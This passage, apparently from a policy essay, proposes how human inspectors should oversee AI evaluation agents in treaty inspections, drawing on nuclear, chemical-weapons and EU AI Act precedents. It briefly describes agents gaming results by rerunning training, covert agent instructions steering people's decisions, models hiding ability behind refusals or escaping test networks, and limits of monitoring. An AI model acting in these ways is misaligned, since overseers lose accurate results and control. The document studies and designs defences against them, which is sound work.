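A defender of Article 14 could also reply, correctly, that it already requires more than a person's presence. Its warning about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, shows that the drafters knew about the problem. But overseers can't identify a wrong output just by knowing that they have this tendency. The article would better meet Green's objection if regulators tested whether overseers catch known mistakes, and it is unclear so far whether they will.

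Another reply is that removing the human could leave nobody to hear a complaint, which matters even if the reviewer rarely catches an error. Green doesn't argue for removing people, though. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before they adopt it. A new inspectorate might struggle to do all this before its first inspection, but it could at least add some findings it knows to be false to the inspector's queue and count how many she sends back. If she approves them all, her review is adding very little.

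### One decision that both governments would name

US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed, in a single sentence, the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that it was new for China in particular. Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* identified it as the notable development in an American summary that otherwise largely repeated the previous year's.

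The sentence was probably easy to accept because neither side had to give anything up. It concerns one decision, which very few people can make, and neither government had said it wanted to give that decision to a computer. It also created no inspections or legal duty.

It doesn't cover anything that happens before the decision. Suppose an AI system reports incoming missiles and recommends a response, and the president has a few minutes to choose. A human still makes the decision, so both governments could say they had kept their word. By the reasoning in SCHUFA, though, the warning might count as the real decision if presidents would follow it in almost every case. A president with no other source of information and no time to find one would be giving only nominal approval.

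The American position became a little more specific in December 2024, when Congress wrote into the annual defence law that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. This covers the steps after the decision, such as turning a key, but still doesn't cover the advice before it.

The agreement didn't extend to other weapons, since the two governments disagreed about the wording on control in the 2026 Geneva talks. They could accept "human control" for a decision that neither expects to automate, but not for weapons that both may want to use at machine speed.

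### What is easiest to agree on, and what is easiest to check?

| Rule | What it names | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Test ban treaty | A product, the reviewed bulletin | How it differs from the automatic list |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | An office, the Executive Council | Who voted and how |
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | A degree of influence | How often the outcome follows the score, if companies release the data |
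| AI Act Article 14 | The ability to overrule a system, plus two people for some matches | Training, controls and signatures |
| US–China statement | A single decision | Almost nothing |

The nuclear statement was the easiest to agree on, but it needed only two governments and bound neither. Among binding rules, naming an office has worked well. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this, and 193 states have joined it. The test ban treaty names a product, and that doesn't seem to have put states off either. India did block the treaty in Geneva, where the negotiating body also works by consensus, but it objected to the lack of a commitment to nuclear disarmament and to the conditions for entry into force. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

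A named product, such as the analysts' bulletin, is easy to check. A government can compare the bulletin with the automatic list, count the changes and look up the recordings behind any it doubts. This shows whether the analysts did anything, but it won't catch an event that both the software and the analysts missed. A Council vote is even easier to verify, but it shows only who took responsibility, because all forty-one governments could vote on a report that none of their delegates had read.

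The question in SCHUFA is the best one because it is about whether the person made any difference, but answering it took a court's finding in one case and a regulator's reconstruction in another. To answer it about a compliance judgement, rival states would have to show each other their deliberations, which few would do.

The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" from the Geneva talks most resembles Article 14 of the EU AI Act. Both describe a quality that human involvement should have and let its extent vary with the circumstances. The EU could adopt Article 14 by majority vote and can leave the details to standards, regulators and courts. The Geneva talks have none of these options, so governments there argue over the wording as if no one will be able to clarify it later.

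## Which evaluation tasks should an inspector perform, approve or delegate?

Nobody seems to have turned the Geneva measures into rules for AI inspections, so the rules, division of labour and treaty wording below are new proposals. Their example is the earlier hacking test, with its 50% limit on break-ins.

### From weapon rules to inspection rules

The five measures in the December 2025 rolling text could become these five rules:

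- Officials judge compliance themselves and sign written reasons.
- A test plan lists the models, tests and computer systems that each agent may touch.
- No agent changes the test plan or the pass mark without an inspector's written permission.
- An inspector can halt a test at any time.
- The test runs in a closed environment built for it.

The rule on changing the plan carries over best, and it can be stricter for inspections than for weapons. Governments argued over which changes to a weapon's mission parameters were "significant", partly because a weapon may have to adjust to what it encounters. The inspectorate can give both governments a sealed copy of the test plan before the final runs. Anyone can then compare the plan with what the agent did, so the rule can forbid every unauthorised change. The agents that repeated their training runs until a useless method looked good would have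 broken the rule on the first extra run.

However, the plan should lock only when the agent has finished searching for the prompts that bring out a model's full ability, because it has to change prompts constantly during that search. The agent's version should also stay fixed during an inspection. Practitioners who tried auditing agents for *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) wanted to know how reliable the agents were and whether their attacks were up to date. The study recommends recording the version of every agent and prompt, and testing them periodically. If an agent's maker updates it halfway through an inspection, a different grader is in effect scoring the later transcripts.

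A power to halt also suits inspections, because inspectors can usually restart a test they have stopped. The GGE on LAWS text accepts a self-destruct mechanism in place of someone who can switch the weapon off, but a comparable mechanism for AI tests, such as a timer, would be little use against a model that had already left its test network. People can also be slow to stop a run. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Software should therefore be able to stop a run by itself, but only an inspector should be able to restart it. The model's release would have to wait while the run was stopped, because otherwise the developer would gain from every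 halt.

The fifth measure combined a defined perimeter with a restriction to military objects. In an AI evaluation, the perimeter becomes a network with no route to the internet, unless the plan allows one. The reasoning behind the restriction also applies quite well, although military objects have no obvious equivalent. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objects that the July 2026 draft no longer limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank remains a military object, but a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the time of the strike. Similarly, a server borrowed from a hospital for the weekend could be holding patients' records again on Monday, so the model should attack only machines that exist for the test.

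In a treaty inspection, the human assessment of legal obligations becomes a human judgement of compliance. This fits well in one respect, because officials have days to decide, whereas a ship's captain may have seconds. But the ambiguity that Sari found in the original requirement remains, since an official might make the judgement herself or only answer for one that an AI agent had made. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people working with AI agents that had covert instructions to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time. It would be safer to let agents assemble the evidence for and against a breach but forbid them to recommend a conclusion. An agent could still bias the case by leaving out evidence, so the officials would also need the logs.

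Limits on scale carry over least well from weapons to inspections. They exist so that people can anticipate a weapon's effects, but inspectors run a test because they can't anticipate the result. Inspectors can still list the machines an agent may touch, much as a commander limits a search area. But capping the number of engagements makes a weapon safer, while a low cap on attempts makes a test less precise, and a short time limit can make a dangerous model look harmless. The plan should instead fix the exact number of final attempts, so that nobody can add runs and keep the ones they like. It should also set a minimum effort for the search that comes before those attempts.

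All five measures restrain a machine that might do too much, but an evaluation agent can also do too little. It might stop its search early, mistake a refusal for a failure or overlook a faked log, and of the rules above it would break only the one on minimum effort. An inspectorate therefore also needs people to check the agent's work, and how they should check it depends on the step.

### Sorting the ten steps

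Four questions help decide how much a person should do at each step. Does the step set a standard, meaning that two competent inspectors with the same logs could disagree? Can the inspectorate repeat the step? Would the inspected party gain from an error? Can a person check the result in the time available?

| Step | Sets a standard? | Repeatable? | How a developer could gain from an error | Checkable in time? | Human role | Main reason |
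|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide what to test | Yes | Until testing starts | The question avoids the model's strengths | Yes, it fills a few pages | Perform | It interprets what the states agreed |
| 2. Confirm the model | Only if versions differ slightly | While the copy exists | Inspectors test a weaker model | Yes, with a fingerprint | Approve | Every later step depends on it |
| 3. Choose or write the tasks | Yes | Yes, with new tasks | The networks are unusually hard | Yes, for 50 networks | Approve | Agents draft well, but some tasks miss their aim |
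| 4. Draw out full ability | Only on when to stop | Yes | Too little effort hides an ability | Only by retrying some failures | Audit | Agents search faster but may stop early |
| 5. Run the tests and keep logs | Not once the plan is fixed | Yes, unless the model escapes | Successful runs go missing | Yes, software can count them | Delegate | It is engineering under a locked plan |
| 6. Grade the answers | Only for open-ended answers | Yes | Successes count as failures | Only a sample | Audit | There are too many to read |
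| 7. Look into odd results | Sometimes | While the logs exist | Refusals pass for inability | Only in part | Perform | A developer can't rehearse against a person's questions |
| 8. Estimate the uncertainty | Only the confidence level | Yes, exactly | Unfavourable runs drop out | Yes, in minutes | Delegate | Anyone can redo the sum |
| 9. Write the finding | Yes, in its emphasis | Until governments act on it | Caveats bury the result | Yes | Approve | Somebody must be able to defend it |
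| 10. Judge compliance | Yes | Hardly, once governments act | A breach has no consequences | Yes | Perform | It applies the states' own standard |

The question about the developer's gain is more useful as a list of what to look for than as a way to assign the steps, because a developer could benefit from an error in any of them. The other three questions mostly determine who does each step. A person performs the first and last steps because both involve interpreting the agreement. When a step sets a standard but an inspector can read the result and send it back, an agent can write the first draft. Grading produces too much output to read in full, so the inspector checks a sample.

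Investigating odd results is an exception because a person should lead it, even though it is mostly measurement and agents can read every log, which no inspector could. A person is likely to make different mistakes from the agent and is harder to rehearse against.

There is some direct evidence that people and AI reviewers notice different things. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examines reviews of the instruction files that programmers write for coding agents. People had raised 1,912 valid concerns about a set of changes to these files. Three AI reviewers looked at the same changes, and the best raised 3.9% of those concerns and the worst 1.3%. About a quarter of the human comments pointed out something missing, compared with 5.4% of the AI comments, which were more often about formatting. The scoring gave the AI reviewers no credit for real problems that people had overlooked,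 so the figures don't show that the AI reviews were worthless. They do suggest that an agent could check fifty simulated networks for broken settings without reporting that none of them resembles a power company's network.

*ProofAgent Harness* (2026) also moves experts towards the start of an evaluation. Its "Human-on-the-Bridge" prepares the test material and doesn't review every response. The table follows this approach for the early steps, but an inspectorate also needs someone to look at the results, because an accused state will want to question a person who has seen them.

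The row on drawing out the model's ability is the most doubtful. An inspector could audit the agent's search by trying to get the model through twenty practice networks it had failed to get through before. If she succeeds with several, the agent stopped too early, but if she fails with all twenty, she may have learned only that she is worse at this than the agent. A second agent from an unrelated developer would probably be a better check, although it would add nothing to the human role.

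### How many transcripts must a person read?

Since reading 10,000 transcripts would take 1,000 hours at six minutes each, an inspector who audits an agent's grades draws a random sample. If the agent has misgraded a share *p* of the transcripts, the chance that any one she draws has the correct grade is 1 − *p*. The chance that all *n* transcripts in her sample have the correct grade is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one is misgraded is therefore:

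1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1% of the grades are wrong, a sample of 299 transcripts has a 95% chance of including at least one that was misgraded. If 0.1% are wrong, the same chance requires a sample of 2,995. Dividing three by the error rate gives the approximate sample size.

The inspector must also notice the error when she reads it. If she notices only 70% of errors, the share she can find falls from 1% to 0.7%, and the sample she needs rises to 427.

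| Share misgraded | Errors the reader notices | Transcripts for a 95% chance of finding one | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 299 | 30 hours |
| 1% | 70% | 427 | 43 hours |
| 1% | 25% | 1,197 | 120 hours |
| 0.1% | All | 2,995 | 300 hours |

Even a 70% catch rate may be too high an estimate. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only between a quarter and a third of the errors planted in them. Reading test transcripts is a different job, but if inspectors had a similar catch rate, they would need a sample of about 900 to 1,200 transcripts.

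The formula assumes that the supply of transcripts is endless and that the sample is random. The first assumption makes little difference at 1%, where the sample could fall from 299 to 294 for a batch of exactly 10,000. At 0.1%, it could fall from 2,995 to 2,588. The second assumption matters more. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them, chosen after automated filtering. That may be a sensible way to look for the worst cases, but because the 50 aren't a random sample, the formula can't give the chance that they reveal a problem the filters missed.

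The 70% figure also depends on the reader having the same chance of noticing every error. If the 30% she misses are all of one kind, such as refusals in a language she doesn't read, she won't find them in a sample of any size.

If an inspector who notices every error finds none in a sample of 299 transcripts, she can be fairly confident that the agent misgraded fewer than 1% of the 10,000, but that could still mean almost a hundred mistakes. That many mistakes could change the measured break-in rate by at most one percentage point, which would leave a model at 60% over the limit but could bring one at 50.4% under it. If the agreement forbids a model ever to give out a complete recipe for a nerve agent, a single transcript could prove a breach, and a sample of 299 has only a 3% chance of including it. Agents therefore have to search every transcript for such a breach, and the inspector uses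 her sample to test the agents.

Smaller samples are common in practice. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that collects and summarises research on how people work with AI. Its developers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an auditing agent from a different company than the agents it audited checked another 30. The auditing agent agreed with 90% of the decisions about which papers to screen out and 83% of those made after a full reading. A sample of 30 is enough to reveal disagreement this frequent, but if only 1% of the decisions were wrong, it would have a 26% chance of including a wrong one. The developers call their own check a sanity check, which seems accurate.

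### Keeping approval from becoming nominal

Planting known errors in transcripts, as suggested earlier for draft findings, would show how many their readers notice. Pistillo and colleagues point to two American precedents. Airport screeners sometimes see fictitious weapons on X-ray screens, and medical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator already knows. No AI company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers. Such tests probably overstate a little how many errors reviewers normally catch, because people are more careful when they suspect a test.

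Tests with planted errors also need to be fairly large. If an inspector catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her measured catch rate is 70%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. She would need a sample of 650 at the low end of that range and 339 at the high end.

Reviewers may check less carefully when they expect few errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer that checked drafts based on company accounts and could look up lines in the original statements. When the researchers fixed the number of lookups, the reviewer caught 32% of the faulty drafts with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. When it could choose, it made fewer lookups if the researchers had told it that errors were rare. If people behave the same way, they will review an agent with a good record less closely each year, and nobody will be reading closely when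 a bad update arrives. The test plan should therefore fix the size of the sample and how much of each transcript the inspector opens.

It also matters whether the inspector grades before or after seeing the AI's grades. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) presents a tool for evaluating documents that makes reviewers finish their own assessment before they can see the AI's. The tool then puts the two side by side and marks the differences. An inspector who graded 427 transcripts this way would save no time on them, but she couldn't simply agree with the agent, and the record of disagreements would show other governments that she had done the work.

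For the finding itself, the inspector needs more than the agent's draft. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. For example, the misleading first score in the hacking test looked complete until an inspector read the logs.

### A stricter plan

Some governments will want people to do more than the table requires. Under a stricter plan, inspectors would perform every decisive test themselves. They would write the tasks, start each attempt, read every log and grade every result. Agents would do only chores such as converting file formats.

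The rule's main attraction is trust, since no state would have to rely on a rival's agent and no developer could practise against one. It would also be easy to explain to a parliament.

The plan would make the results much less precise, so although it sounds safest, it could let more dangerous models through. Suppose it takes an hour to read the log of one attempt. Fifty networks would take about a week of work and a thousand would take six months, so inspectors would probably settle for about fifty. As the earlier example of the cautious inspectorate showed, they would then fail about two times in three to reach a finding against a model with a true break-in rate of 60%. With a thousand networks, they would almost never fail to reach one.

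Inspectors would also be slower than agents at trying out prompts and tools, so they would more often underestimate what a model can do. *ProofAgent Harness* adds that human review becomes inconsistent as well as expensive when it has to cover every transcript. A larger staff would speed up the work but make the inconsistency worse, and each additional reader could leak a developer's secrets.

The stricter plan makes more sense for a few disputed cases. If a state rejects a finding, inspectors from both sides could repeat perhaps twenty attempts by hand, in the same room. This could show whether the agents had made up their results, though twenty attempts would be too few to establish a break-in rate.

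### A looser plan

Under a looser plan, agents would qualify for each task by measured accuracy, the way a laboratory certifies an instrument. People would have to approve an agent's transcript grades until it graded as accurately as trained inspectors, after which it would take over grading without their approval.

Statisticians have designed tests for whether an AI can replace human graders. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares an AI with each human grader in turn and accepts it if it does better than at least half of them, after an allowance for its lower cost. The test requires the same people to grade every item, which would be difficult for an inspectorate whose staff are spread across several inspections. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement.

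Their test starts with items that at least three people have graded. It replaces one of the human grades on each item with the AI's and measures whether the graders still agree as much as before. The agreement score is 1 when graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. If *R*ₕ is the score for people alone and *R*ₘ is the score after the swap, the AI is acceptable, for the panel size on which the researchers calibrated the test, when:

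*R*ₘ > *R*ₕ − 0.1 × (1 − *R*ₕ)

In other words, swapping in the AI may increase disagreement by at most a tenth. If the inspectors' agreement score is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so the score with the AI must stay above 0.56. To allow for chance, the test repeats the comparison on many random redraws of the items and grades, and the AI must stay within this limit in about 95% of them.

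Omar and colleagues tested 18 AI models on 20 sets of human judgements. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, and in 95 when each model used the prompt style that suited it best. The result depended mainly on the task, so an agent that qualified to grade hacking attempts would need to qualify again for biology. About 100 items were often enough for the test. Three inspectors each grading 100 transcripts, at six minutes per transcript, would need 30 hours in total, about the same as a single audit of 299 transcripts. An agent that passed could then grade every inspection until its maker released a new version.

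This test would need few resources, and the human role would shrink as agents improved without anyone renegotiating the treaty. But the test measures agreement with people, so if all three inspectors mistake refusals for failures, an agent that makes the same mistake will pass. The 100 transcripts would probably come from past inspections, so they wouldn't contain a trap that a developer had built for this particular agent. An inspectorate could add traps of its own, but only ones it had thought of.

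An agent also can't qualify this way for tasks on which people don't share a standard. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where the human agreement score is at least 0.2. A compliance judgement on which American and Chinese officials always split along national lines would probably score lower. States would also have to negotiate the tolerance of one tenth, because it too is a choice of standard.

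The looser plan therefore suits the two audited steps better than the whole inspection. If an agent passed, humans could check a smaller sample of its grades, but they would still need to check some, because those checks would reveal a bad update or a new trick.

### Wording that might avoid Geneva's stall

States would still have to negotiate any of these plans, and the November review conference showed again how much can depend on one word. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, so states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

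An AI agreement could avoid some of these disputes by specifying tasks instead of relying on adjectives to describe human control and AI systems. The text negotiated in Geneva called for "context-appropriate" human control and for weapons that were "predictable" and "explainable". According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation found the last two terms difficult because they have separate technical meanings, and supported putting "adequately" in front of them. That might have brought governments closer to agreeing on a text, but they would then have had to decide what was adequate. Human Rights Watch had already said in January that how the text describes human control matters more than which term it uses.

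An inspection clause could specify tasks instead of using words such as "meaningful". For example, it might require an inspector to grade 427 randomly drawn transcripts and record each grade before seeing the agent's. Two governments that disagree about the nature of human control could both accept such a clause, and either could later check whether the inspector had followed it.

A good objection to naming tasks is that "identify" was also the name of a task, and delegates spent years on it and found five meanings. Naming a task helps only if the task produces something an outsider can examine, such as the reviewed bulletin in Vienna, a file of 427 grades with their times, or a signed test plan. "Investigate odd results" doesn't, so the clause would have to require something like a written explanation of every attempt that stopped early.

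An inspector can also perform a named task badly and still comply with the clause, for example by rushing through all 427 transcripts in an afternoon. A minimum time would mostly encourage her to leave the file open without reading it. It would be better to plant errors and require another inspector to repeat the sample if she misses too many.

A list this specific will also go out of date, so it should be in an annex that governments can change without reopening the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* shows how this can work. An ordinary amendment needs a special conference at which a majority of all the parties vote in favour and none votes against, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify it. Changes to the annexes can follow a quicker route if they are only administrative or technical:

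1. A state proposes a change, and the head of the organisation has 60 days to evaluate it.
2. The Executive Council has 90 days to recommend that the parties accept or reject it.
3. If the Council recommends acceptance and no state objects within 90 days, the change is approved.
4. If a state does object, the conference of all the parties decides at its next session.
5. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the parties receive notice of it.

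The Geneva talks lack the fourth stage, in which the chemical weapons conference can decide by a two-thirds majority if it can't reach consensus.

Speed is still a problem. Even without any objection, the quick route takes 420 days if everyone uses the full time allowed. The Conference of the States Parties' *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records a change to the list of the most tightly controlled chemicals, which the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed in October 2018 and the conference adopted in November 2019. Thirteen months is quick for a treaty but may be too slow for AI. An AI annex would need shorter deadlines, or it could leave the sample sizes and the list of qualified agents to the inspectorate's own staff.

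Governments may also doubt that the choice between a person and a machine is a technical matter. A state could propose moving "write the finding" from approve to delegate and call this an administrative update. A few years of such small changes could remove most of the human role. The Chemical Weapons Convention guards against a similar risk by excluding certain parts of its annexes, including the one on challenge inspections, from its quick amendment procedure. An AI treaty could do the same by stating in its main text that a person must judge compliance and that the inspector can halt a test, and leaving the other steps to the annex.

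The voting rule is harder to copy. In a treaty that almost every state has joined, a state that loses a vote on an annex usually has reason to stay. An AI agreement would depend mostly on the United States and China, and neither is likely to join if other members could outvote it and let an agent it distrusts grade its models. Both would probably insist on a veto over that part of the annex, which would restore the consensus rule for the changes most likely to cause a dispute.
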